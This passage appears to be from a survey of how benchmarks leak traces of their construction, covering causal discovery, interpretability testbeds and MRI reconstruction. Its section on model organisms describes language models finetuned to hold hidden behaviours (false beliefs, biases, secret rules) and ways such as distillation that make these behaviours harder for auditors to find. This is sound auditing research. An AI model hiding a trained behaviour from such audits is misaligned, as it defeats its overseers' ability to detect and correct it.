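In the table, a higher mean effect and a lower omission rate are better. GRNBoost is a non-causal method that uses decision trees to predict each gene from all the others. GES searches for an equivalence class of causal graphs, and GIES extends it to interventional data. DCDI-G fits neural networks to both observational and interventional data.

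| Method | Uses knock-downs | K562: mean effect | K562: omission rate | RPE1: mean effect | RPE1: omission rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRNBoost | No | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| sortnregress | No | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.114 |
| NOTEARS (linear) | No | 0.164 | 0.188 | 0.164 | 0.138 |
| PC | No | 0.152 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.131 |
| GES | No | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.133 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 0.183 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
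| DCDI-G | Yes | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.188 | 0.135 |

Chevalley and colleagues concluded that methods given the knock-down data did not outperform methods given only data from control cells, although experimental data should in theory make the graph easier to find. They also concluded that methods derived from causal theory did no better than simpler ones. In a ranking that weighted the two scores equally, GRNBoost tied for first on K562, and sortnregress, the variance-sorting baseline, came first on RPE1.

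### How much of this is the methods' fault

Most of the methods could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split them into groups of 30 genes for PC, GES and GIES and 50 for DCDI-G, ran the method on each group and combined the results. The combined graph cannot contain a path between genes in different groups. If it covers the 622 genes knocked down in K562, only about 5% of gene pairs fall within the same group of 30.

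This grouping severely limits how far a method can lower its omission rate. NOTEARS drew hardly any arrows, so its rate of 0.188 must be close to the share of all pairs with a detectable effect. Even a method that found every effect inside its groups of 30 could have lowered the rate to only about 0.18. GIES scored 0.183. The omission rates therefore reflect the grouping and give almost no information about how well these methods infer causes.

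Splitting the genes into groups cannot explain the poor results of NOTEARS, which ran on the whole set. The comparison of GES with GIES is also fair, because both ran on groups of 30 genes. GIES gained nothing from its additional data, and its mean effect on RPE1 even tended to fall as it received more knock-downs.

The simple methods' good results also need qualifying. GRNBoost ranked highly because it drew so many arrows that it missed few interactions. Chevalley and colleagues also compared each graph with databases of known interactions between genes and proteins. On K562, GRNBoost found 68% of the listed interactions, but only 22% of its arrows matched one, compared with 26% of arrows drawn at random. On RPE1, 9% of its arrows matched, compared with 14% of random arrows.

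Chevalley and colleagues suggest that the real data have some varsortability, which sortnregress exploits and most other methods do not. The first score may also favour sortnregress. Doubling the values of B doubles the Wasserstein distance, so genes with large variances tend to show large effects, and sortnregress always points its arrows at the gene with the larger variance. Chevalley and colleagues adjusted the counts for differences between batches of cells, but this does not put the genes on a common scale. The omission rate uses a rank-based test, so rescaling a gene does not affect it. By that measure, sortnregress did fairly well on RPE1 but hardly better than NOTEARS on K562, so the evidence for varsortability in these data is mixed.

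The knock-downs are a much better reference than the Sachs graph because they measure the effects themselves, but they don't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. If A changes B and B changes C, knocking down A also changes C, so a method that wrongly draws A → C is rewarded if the effect is strong. A method that correctly listed every direct arrow, including weak ones, could have a lower mean effect than one that listed only the strongest effects, direct or indirect. The scores can therefore show that a method misses effects or predicts weak ones, but not how close its graph is to the true one.

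The databases are weaker evidence because they are incomplete and favour well-studied genes. One of them also counts two genes being active together as evidence of a link, which is the same kind of information the methods take from the data. For the RPE1 cell line, part of the reference came from a different line, because biologists have studied RPE1 less.

### The 2023 challenge

The drug company GSK then ran a contest for methods that made better use of the knock-downs. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, reported that the best entries did far better than the older methods and that several improved with more interventions. The table shows results on K562, first with all the knock-downs and then with a quarter of them.

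| Method | Mean effect, all | Omission rate, all | Mean effect, quarter | Omission rate, quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MeanDifference | 0.590 | 0.170 | 0.401 | 0.177 |
| BetterBoost | 0.447 | 0.165 | 0.345 | 0.183 |
| SparseRC | 0.357 | 0.165 | 0.291 | 0.164 |
| DCDI-G | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| GIES | 0.155 | 0.183 | 0.153 | 0.179 |

MeanDifference ranks pairs of genes by the size of a difference in averages instead of searching for a graph. For each knocked-down gene A and every other gene B, it subtracts B's average expression in the cells where A was knocked down from B's average in the control cells. In the version shown, it draws arrows for the top 1,000 pairs. The size of the difference can never exceed the Wasserstein distance between B's two distributions, and it equals that distance when the knock-down shifts the whole distribution in one direction. MeanDifference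 therefore ranks pairs by nearly the same quantity that the benchmark uses to score them.

This is legitimate, because the scoring uses different cells. But those cells have the same genes knocked down, so a high score shows that an effect measured in some cells recurs in others, not that the method can infer an effect nobody has measured. BetterBoost similarly uses a statistical test for a shift in B, and falls back on GRNBoost's scores where there is no knock-down. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge that the leading entries generalize poorly to genes that were not knocked down. These entries also analyze each pair of genes separately, so many of their arrows probably represent indirect effects.

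SparseRC comes closer to the original aim. It assumes that in each cell only a few genes receive substantial input from outside the network, and that the effects spread from them to other genes along the arrows. It borrows the cycle constraint from NOTEARS, replaces squared error with absolute error, and ignores the arrows into a gene in cells where that gene was knocked down. With a quarter of the knock-downs, its omission rate barely changed, and it rose to second place in the K562 ranking. Its results suggest that the cycle constraint did not cause NOTEARS's poor performance on these data.

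The challenge partly solved the problem. It showed that the knock-down data contained information the older methods had missed, which strengthens the case against those methods. Poor settings probably don't explain why DCDI missed it, because other entrants tried to get the same improvement by tuning DCDI and largely failed. Inferring the effects of genes that nobody has knocked down remains much harder.

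### Models trained on simulated graphs

Some newer methods learn causal discovery from examples. Their developers simulate many tables from known graphs and train a neural network to predict the graph from the table. If they test the network on tables from a similar simulator, it has the same advantage as a CT solver trained and tested on one program's output. Public benchmarks make this problem worse over time because developers can add them to the training data of later models.

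In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these pretrained models and 11 other methods on 1,200 simulated systems. Of these systems, 1,000 used random graphs with many kinds of equation and noise. Another 100 modelled everyday processes, such as wildfire smoke entering a house, and the last 100 contained scientific formulas, such as the one that converts a barometer reading to its sea-level value. The researchers released half of the systems and kept the rest for later tests.

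To see whether familiarity inflated the scores, they went through the papers and code of each model and listed the types of graph, equation and noise in its training data. They then compared its lead over four conventional search methods on familiar and unfamiliar types:

relative lead = (model's F1 − average F1 of the four methods) / average F1 of the four methods

FoundCause, the most accurate model, had a lead of about 60% on both familiar and unfamiliar types. TabCausal's lead was about 26% on familiar types and 22% on unfamiliar ones. The largest difference between the two for any model was six percentage points, so familiarity with particular types seems to explain little of the scores.

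However, the check covers only one ingredient at a time, so a table with an unfamiliar type of noise may still have a familiar graph and familiar equations. It also depends on what developers disclosed, and it cannot detect an advantage that comes from regularities common to all the simulators.

Li and colleagues also ran the methods on 13 real tables with published graphs. The F1 scores below are for data without interventions.

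| Model | Random graphs | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas | Real tables |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

FoundCause led on all three kinds of simulated data, but on measured data it scored about two thirds lower than it had on random graphs. CDFM's score fell very little, and it came first. Neither the familiarity check nor the more realistic simulations indicated that this would happen.

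Errors in the published graphs could lower every method's scores, but they would not obviously hurt FoundCause so much more than CDFM. The result is therefore good evidence that the ranking on simulated data did not carry over to these tables, though only weak evidence that CDFM is the best choice for real data. Li and colleagues note that the graphs come from experts or experiments, and that nobody has independently verified them as the one true answer. One of the 13 tables is the Sachs data, four come from a single source, PetShop, and each method's scores varied widely from table to table.

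### Systems with better-known causes

Two of the 13 datasets come from Causal Chambers, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel built for testing causal methods. Researchers can intervene on both devices under controlled conditions. They provide a stronger reference than an expert's graph of a cell, because someone who doubts an arrow can change the supposed cause and see whether the effect follows. Failure there would count strongly against a method, unless the device broke one of the method's stated assumptions. But the averages in the table combine these two datasets with the other 11, so they do not isolate such a failure. Success on the wind tunnel would also not show how well a method handles the feedback loops and unmeasured causes common in cells.

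CausalRivers applies a similar idea to time series, using river measurements and a reference graph that its makers built. Li and colleagues describe it but left it out of their comparison, which covers ordinary tabular data.

Seven of the real tables, including both Causal Chambers devices, also contain data from interventions. When Li and colleagues supplied these data, TabCausal and three other methods improved, while GIES hardly changed. GIES also failed to benefit from the knock-downs in CausalBench, but it had gained little from interventions on simulated data either. On the random graphs, its F1 was 0.48 with 1,000 ordinary observations and did not change when interventional data replaced 200 of them. The CausalBench result may therefore reflect a weakness that simulations can also reveal, rather than good simulated performance that failed to transfer.

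## Interpretability testbeds that carry traces of their construction

Researchers who plant a known mechanism in a neural network can leave marks that make the mechanism easy to find, just as the usual method for simulating graphs left the causal order visible in the variances. These marks appear both in small networks built to run a known program and in language models trained to have a known behaviour.

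### Networks compiled from programs

Transformers, the networks behind language models, have two types of layer. Attention layers contain heads that copy information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. Both add their results to a list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

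*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler splits the program into steps and works out which values each step can produce. Steps that handle one position at a time become MLPs, and steps that combine information across positions become attention heads. The compiler then arranges these in layers and writes out the weights. In the example, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks so far.

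Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, so features never overlap, unlike those in the artificial activations used to test sparse autoencoders. The example network has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of the two computed variables. It also contains an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing, because the architecture always pairs attention layers with MLPs. Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero. A researcher could therefore probably find the circuit in this example just by listing the layers whose weights are not all zero.

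In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used Tracr to compile about 533,000 random programs into transformers, then trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. The decompiler probably relies on the regular way Tracr lays out weights, since it was trained only on Tracr weights. Thurnherr and Riesen did not try it on ordinary trained networks, whose weights they describe as dense and unstructured.

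Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which forces features to overlap. But Gupta and colleagues observe that any component whose weights were all zero before compression still has all-zero weights afterward.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

To get known circuits with more natural weights, Gupta and colleagues trained new networks using Tracr's networks as templates. For each component of a template, they chose in advance which component of the new network should do the same job. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 85 transformers made this way and one trained on the task of predicting "Mary".

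The training relies on interchange interventions. The researcher runs a network on a base input *b* but replaces one component's activations with those it would have on a source input *s*. Suppose the base is "xacx" and the source is "aaxx". If the template's marks for "x" come from the source, its answers change to 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2. The new network should give the same answers when the researcher makes the same swap in its corresponding MLP. Interchange intervention training penalises any difference:

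L_IIT = Σ Loss(H(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V)))

Here *H* is the template, *N* is the new network, *V* is a component of the template, and Π(V) is its counterpart. H(b, s, V) is the template's output on *b* when the activations of *V* come from *s*.

This loss ignores components that have no counterpart in the template. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. Its one assigned component computes 3x + 2, while two others compute x and −x, which cancel out. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 4, the normal output is 5, and swapping the assigned component correctly changes it to 14, so the loss is zero. But swapping only the component that computes x changes the output from 5 to 8, so a component outside the supposed circuit affects the answer.

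Gupta and colleagues' stricter version adds a second loss:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, N(b, s, U))

Here *U* is a component with no counterpart, and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. Swapping *U* should leave the answer unchanged, so the 8 in the example now counts as an error. A third loss penalises wrong answers when nothing is swapped. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until each passed both swapping tests on all the validation data.

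The resulting circuits are still imperfect ground truth. The strictness loss lets an outside component contribute a constant amount, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing, but setting the component to zero removes that amount. In one network, half of the outside components changed at least 75% of the answers when set to zero, although swapping them had no effect. Testing one component at a time also misses components that can stand in for each other. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components with their average activations at once, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. They note that such a large change can put any network into an unnatural state, so a drop does not prove that the circuit is incomplete. For 69 later networks, they swapped a random selection of outside components together during training to discourage this redundancy.

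### How realistic the trained networks are

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with ones trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. For the program that counts "x", they measured how far each network's distribution of weights in one layer was from the ordinary network's, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.16 for InterpBench's network and 6.87 for Tracr's. Weights of each size are therefore about as common in the InterpBench network as in the ordinary one, but they may be arranged differently.

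A second check used ACDC, a circuit-discovery method that works backwards from the output and drops each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Gupta and colleagues disabled the components that ACDC rejected at different thresholds and recorded each network's accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracy of the InterpBench networks correlated with that of the ordinary networks at 0.80 on average, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's networks. ACDC also identified circuit components at least as well in Tracr's networks as in InterpBench's for almost every task, which suggests that compiled networks are easier to analyse. The ordinary networks in these checks were small and performed one task each, so the checks do not show how closely InterpBench's networks resemble a language model.

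In their 2024 comparison of five circuit-discovery methods, ACDC did significantly better than both subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components or connections, and edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection. ACDC did not do significantly better or worse than a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. Earlier tests on circuits worked out by hand had not shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better.

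The new ranking may partly reflect how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until the scores were perfect. They suggested that the small gradients could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. They consider InterpBench's networks so simple that any good method should pass the test, but a method that depends on gradients could fail it and still work on a language model with larger gradients.

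### Circuits that stand out by effect size

The strictness loss leaves another mark, because it trains components outside the circuit to have almost no effect on the answer. Gupta and colleagues measured each component's effect as the share of answers that changed when they swapped it. In the network that counts "x", swapping any circuit component changed every answer, while swapping any outside component changed at most 9%. In the network trained on "Mary", the figures were at least 48% for circuit components and at most 0.1% for outside ones. Circuit components had larger effects than all the outside ones in 15 of the 16 main networks. The exception was a network that copies its input.

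Ranking components by effect size should therefore find the circuit components almost perfectly. This is an inference from the published effects, since Gupta and colleagues did not test such a ranking. They also scored methods mainly on connections, and knowing the right components is not enough to determine which of them are connected.

Effects are much less distinct in GPT-2 small, the language model where researchers first found the circuit for the "Mary" task. The average effect was 2.8% for components in the circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside. Gupta and colleagues excluded one MLP from these averages. It changed 99.9% of the answers, and the original researchers had not studied it. Gupta and colleagues take the overlap as a reason to use InterpBench, because it casts doubt on the circuit found by hand. But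 if that circuit is roughly right, the overlap means InterpBench is easier than the real task.

Effect size is a fairer clue than variance was in causal discovery, because it does not depend on arbitrary units and a circuit is meant to affect the behaviour. A method can therefore legitimately use effect size on InterpBench, but its score there is little evidence of how well it would handle many small, overlapping effects.

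Researchers continue to build on these networks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components in 84 circuits to InterpBench, to test whether language models can explain what each component does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses both Tracr and InterpBench. It describes InterpBench's retrained networks as matching the weight distribution of ordinarily trained ones and as "claimed to be more realistic" than Tracr's.

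Another approach is to plant no circuit. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could succeed on the training data by checking either that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. The researchers found out which rule each network had learned by testing it on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but are not nested. This gave them a known answer to predict without their having to design how the networks computed it.

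Some attention heads tracked whether the brackets were properly nested, and networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Yet disabling the heads showed that some worked against that rule. A component's effect on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones. A method that ranks components by effect size could therefore do well on InterpBench and still be a poor guide to what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs. The bracket experiment provides a known behaviour but no known circuit, so it cannot test whether a method has found the right components.

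### Traces of narrow finetuning

Model organisms are usually much larger than these networks. Researchers normally make one by finetuning an existing language model, which means training it further, on examples of a single behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this leaves traces in the model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text.

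They examined 33 organisms based on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as incorrect rules for baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, which made them misbehave more widely, and six gave hints about a secret word in a game. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

For each organism, Minder and colleagues ran the original and finetuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five positions, they calculated the average difference in activations at the middle layer:

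δ = average of (h_finetuned − h_original)

They then read this difference in three ways. Logit lens converts the difference into the words it makes more likely. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt designed to make the model name what it represents. Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while the model generates text. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words from Patchscope were relevant to the finetuning. For the cat-loving model, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though its training data contained only numbers.

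Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each organism had been trained to do. Other agents could only chat with the models and were given ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts the researchers had used for steering. A separate language model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject, while higher grades required specific details.

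| Information given to the agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent that could send no prompts still did far better than the one that could send 50. The chat-only agents did well on the secret-word models, whose replies openly showed that they were playing a game. The trace also remained readable when Minder and colleagues compared five of the false-fact organisms with versions of the models from before any chat training. The agent did about as well, even though the difference then included all the effects of chat training.

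They suspected overfitting. A model finetuned only on documents about false baking rules, for example, can reduce its training error by always expecting text about baking. To test this, they replaced only the part of three models' activations that lay along δ with the original model's values. All three then predicted their finetuning documents less well. Two predicted ordinary text better, which suggests that the shift had been worsening their predictions on other subjects. For the third, a Gemma model, the effect on ordinary text was no clearer than when they used random directions instead of δ.

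Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. A method that finds the traces of narrow finetuning may therefore fail on a behaviour that a model learned during broader training.

### Mixing in other data, and the 2026 replies

If overfitting to one subject causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed their 40,000 false-fact documents with different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts, none of the agents averaged above 2. But the model that lost its trace fastest, Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, so part of the improvement may have come from weakening the trained behaviour.

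Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by matching how often their organisms showed the behaviour. They trained 61 organisms, based on two models with about a billion parameters each, to believe false baking facts, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military contexts. One of their tests used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour substantially harder to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

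These results are partly compatible with the earlier ones. Minder and colleagues tested organisms trained on synthetic documents and read the average activation difference directly. When Szablewski and colleagues used logit lens, mixing did tend to make the behaviours less readable, though many scores were too close to noise to interpret. Mixing may remove one readable trace while leaving others that an oracle can use.

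Two other ways of making organisms reduced readability more consistently. The first altered data in the original model's preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The second was distillation, in which a fresh model of a different type learns from an organism's answers. The oracle identified the behaviour in 16.3% of tests on distilled models and 41.1% of tests on organisms trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data have an unnatural style, which distilled models do not acquire because they are trained only on the organism's ordinary-looking answers.

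A model organism that is harder to interpret is not necessarily more realistic. Altering the original training data is plausibly realistic because it imitates how a behaviour might arise in practice. Distillation is harder to defend as realistic, since its main appeal is that it produces difficult tests easily. If naturally acquired behaviours are easier to interpret than distilled ones, tests built by distillation will make a useful method look worse than it is.

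Finetuning can also damage a model in ways that hide its behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied organisms that other researchers had trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some answered with a single word even when asked to explain themselves. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 organisms with preference pairs, which preserved more of the original model's abilities. The rules became easier to recover with logit lens in the organisms whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

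The pattern was less consistent in a new set of organisms that Wang and colleagues trained to show bias in medical decisions. A related method, the Jacobian lens, revealed more of the bias in racially biased organisms that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of it in gender-biased organisms that had kept more chat ability. Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations and do not show that preserving abilities changes how well a method works.

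They also advise against routinely mixing in chat data. It made the organisms' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons, partly because the organisms copied the style of the added data. As an alternative, they move the finetuned weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_finetuned

For one model organism with an age bias, setting *q* to 0.8 kept the bias about as frequent as before, while values of 0.6 or less weakened it too much. Moving the weights back towards their original values restored medical accuracy and made the reasoning more natural.

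### Controls that use only the trace

In causal discovery, sortnregress showed how well a method could score on synthetic benchmarks using only variance to order the variables. The equivalent for an interpretability testbed is a simple method that uses only the suspected trace of the testbed's construction.

| Testbed | Suspected mark | Simple control |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | Unused components have zero weights | Select every component with non-zero weights |
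| InterpBench | Components outside the circuit have almost no effect | Rank components by the effect of swapping each one |
| Model organisms | Activations shift on unrelated text | Guess the behaviour from the shift without questioning the model |

Minder and colleagues' agent with no further prompts comes close to the last control, although it also saw 20 steered and 20 ordinary answers. It identified the general subject for 82% of the organisms, so a new auditing method that matches this rate on the same organisms may be doing no more than reading the trace. This comparison is fair only if the new method can also use the original model, because Szablewski and colleagues found that methods generally did worse without it.

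Researchers could then remove the trace and repeat the test, as Reisach and colleagues did by standardising their data. One way is to replace the activations along δ with the original model's, but this might also remove some of the behaviour. Researchers would have to check that the organism still behaves as intended before concluding that an auditing method failed to detect the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues use the activation difference to check the model organism itself. They count how many of the words decoded from the difference are relevant to the planted behaviour. This count is a counterpart to varsortability for model organisms. Narrow finetuning does not always leave such a trace, since their medical organisms showed almost none even without added data.

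Even so, an auditing agent could often find the bias in these organisms by chatting with them. It succeeded more often with organisms that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). Reading what the model writes is therefore a second simple control. Three interpretability tools improved on this control for racial bias, but steering the model towards honesty lowered the agent's average score for age bias by 0.21 on the five-point scale.

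## Medical image reconstruction: processed data, phantoms and clinical images

Researchers who want to shorten MRI scans can test their methods on scans of real patients, so they rarely need simulated anatomy. But software has often already altered those scans, and the alterations can make a method look much better than it is.

### What an MRI scanner measures

An MRI scanner records an image indirectly, by measuring spatial frequencies, the strengths of the waves that add up to the image. Researchers call the grid of these measurements k-space. Slow waves, which carry the broad areas of light and dark, are at its centre, and rapid waves, which carry edges and fine detail, are towards the outside.

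The scanner fills k-space one line at a time. According to *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020), hardware limits on the magnetic fields determine how fast it can do this, so the main way to shorten a scan is to measure fewer lines. A scan with fourfold acceleration (4×) measures a quarter of the lines and takes roughly a quarter of the time.

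Skipping lines makes the image ambiguous. In an image of four pixels in a row, with values x₁ to x₄, the strength of the most rapid wave is x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄. If the scanner skips that measurement, the images (1, 1, 2, 2) and (1.1, 0.9, 2.1, 1.9) produce the same data. A reconstruction method can choose between them only by assuming something about what images look like. Most scanners also record with several coils at once, each most sensitive to the tissue near it, which makes up for some of the missing lines.

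To test a method, researchers usually take a complete scan, delete some of its lines of data, and compare the reconstruction with the image from the complete scan. This is called retrospective undersampling. In prospective undersampling, the scanner skips the lines during the scan, so there is no complete scan of the same moment for comparison.

### Finished images turned back into raw data

Retrospective tests should start from raw k-space data, but few public databases offer them. Many more offer finished images, so researchers often apply a Fourier transform to these and treat the result as if a scanner had measured it. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can inflate the scores of three well-known kinds of method.

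One cause is zero-padding. Many scanners enlarge an image by surrounding the measured k-space with zeros, which adds pixels but no information. The software then combines the images from the different coils by squaring them, adding them and taking the square root, which replaces the zeros with small artificial values. Anyone who later transforms the stored image gets a large k-space that looks fully measured, although only its centre holds real data.

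Test patterns usually sample the centre of k-space more densely than the edges, so they include more of the measured data than their nominal rate suggests. Shimron and colleagues generated patterns that kept 17% of the whole grid, a sixfold acceleration. With 2× padding, which scanners often apply by default, the patterns kept 24% or 38% of the measured region, depending on how densely they sampled the centre. If the padding doubles both sides of the grid, the measured region is a quarter of the grid, and the 38% patterns place more than half of their samples there. A researcher would report sixfold acceleration when the actual acceleration was 4.1-fold or 2.6-fold.

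To measure the effect on scores, Shimron and colleagues prepared padded and unpadded versions of the same knee scans from fastMRI, a public collection of raw scans from NYU and Facebook AI Research. They tuned, trained and tested three methods separately on each version, at a nominal fourfold acceleration. Compressed sensing is based on the assumption that a few standard patterns, here wavelets, can describe the image. Dictionary learning derives the patterns from the scan itself. The third method was a neural network trained on examples. The table gives the normalised root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

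| Method | Preference for the centre | Unpadded | 2× padding | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compressed sensing | Weak | 0.0131 | 0.0098 | −26% |
| Compressed sensing | Strong | 0.0119 | 0.0079 | −34% |
| Dictionary learning | Weak | 0.0167 | 0.0106 | −37% |
| Dictionary learning | Strong | 0.0138 | 0.0080 | −42% |
| Neural network | Weak | 0.0131 | 0.0081 | −38% |
| Neural network | Strong | 0.0114 | 0.0068 | −41% |

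None of these reductions reflects a better method. Shimron and colleagues accept that inflated scores are sometimes still useful for comparing methods, but point out that researchers also compare acceleration factors across papers, which makes careful work on raw data look uncompetitive. Their table also suggests that padding can change how methods compare. When sampling weakly favoured the centre, compressed sensing and the neural network tied on unpadded data, but after padding the network's error was 17% lower.

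Compression can change a comparison even more. The JPEG format saves space by discarding detail, and Shimron and colleagues repeated the experiment with images compressed to different degrees. These are the errors at twofold acceleration:

| Method | No compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compressed sensing | 0.0091 | 0.0030 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.0114 | 0.0073 |
| Neural network | 0.0064 | 0.0036 |

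The network had the lowest error on uncompressed images, but compressed sensing had the lowest error on heavily compressed ones. Compression makes images simpler, which suits compressed sensing because it assumes simplicity. The reference image has lost the same detail, so leaving that detail out of the reconstruction doesn't increase the error. The error therefore fell even as the images became visibly worse. In one example with the default level of compression, the reconstruction looked much like the one made without compression, but its error was 30% lower.

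Shimron and colleagues then gave unprocessed scans to networks they had trained on processed ones. Performance fell for networks trained on compressed data, and by up to 47% for those trained on padded data. The reconstructions were blurrier, and some fine details around the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, were barely visible.

This is strong evidence that hidden processing can inflate a score, because the researchers added each processing step themselves and changed nothing else. It does not show how many published results are inflated this way. Shimron and colleagues say only that, as reviewers, they had noticed the practice becoming more common. Even their unprocessed test was easier than a real scan, because they used images without the phase that a scanner records. The k-space of such an image is symmetric, so half of it determines the other half.

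They recommend that database curators describe every processing step, and that researchers inspect k-space for an artificial border and crop it.

### Noise in the reference image

Using raw data does not make a test fully independent of its reference image. In fastMRI, the reference image is computed from the full set of measured lines, and the method receives some of those same lines. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the retained lines therefore agree with the reference exactly, as though the scanner had no noise. They regard this as a form of inverse crime, because the reference image treats the noise as part of the correct answer.

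The effect appeared in two contests based on fastMRI, held in 2019 and 2020. The organisers first ranked entries by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images and averages the results. Identical images score 1. Muckley and colleagues report that one entrant in 2019 used a separate model to add background noise back to its images. In 2020, a team that made the empty background almost black lost about 0.3 in SSIM, although the background has no clinical importance. Ignoring the background would have raised that team's score considerably, but not enough to make it a finalist.

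### Phantoms and total variation

A phantom can favour a method even if nobody has processed the data. The Shepp–Logan phantom, with its ten overlapping ellipses, is flat within each region and changes only at the edges. Total-variation methods assume almost exactly this. The total variation of an image is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and the method solves

minimise TV(x) subject to A x = y

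where *A* computes the measured frequencies and *y* is the data. Penalising absolute differences favours images in which most differences are zero.

In the four-pixel example, every image that fits the data has the form (1 + t, 1 − t, 2 + t, 2 − t), and its total variation is 4|t| + |1 + 2t|. This is smallest when t is 0, so the method always returns (1, 1, 2, 2). If the object consists of two flat regions, this is exactly right. If it is (1.1, 0.9, 2.1, 1.9), perhaps because the tissue has a fine texture, the method removes the texture.

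Candès, Romberg and Tao (2006), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, recovered the phantom exactly from 22 lines through the centre of k-space. On the 512 × 512 grid in *On the role of total variation in compressed sensing* (2014), those lines cover less than 5% of the frequencies, which is more than twentyfold acceleration. According to the 2014 paper, this work motivated much of the following decade's research on compressed sensing. Candès and colleagues noted that the result was not special to this phantom. The theory also covers other images with few jumps between neighbouring pixels, but anatomical images meet that condition only approximately.

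The phantom remains a standard test. *Enhanced total variation minimization for stable image reconstruction* (2022) reports an SSIM of 1.0000 for its method in all six sampling settings on noise-free phantom data. It also tests photographs and medical images. *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Regularized Reconstruction Methods for Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2026) calls the phantom particularly suitable for judging edges and stability. It presents total variation's good result as evidence of robustness, while attributing that result to the match between the method and the phantom. That match is a reason to doubt that the result would hold for textured tissue.

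Genzel and colleagues compared total variation with neural networks on synthetic and clinical data. On noise-free signals made of flat segments, total variation is guaranteed to recover the signal exactly, and no network can be expected to match that. On real knee scans from fastMRI, the networks did better even without added noise, while total variation blurred fine details into what the researchers call an "oil painting" effect. The ranking on flat signals therefore didn't predict the ranking on clinical images.

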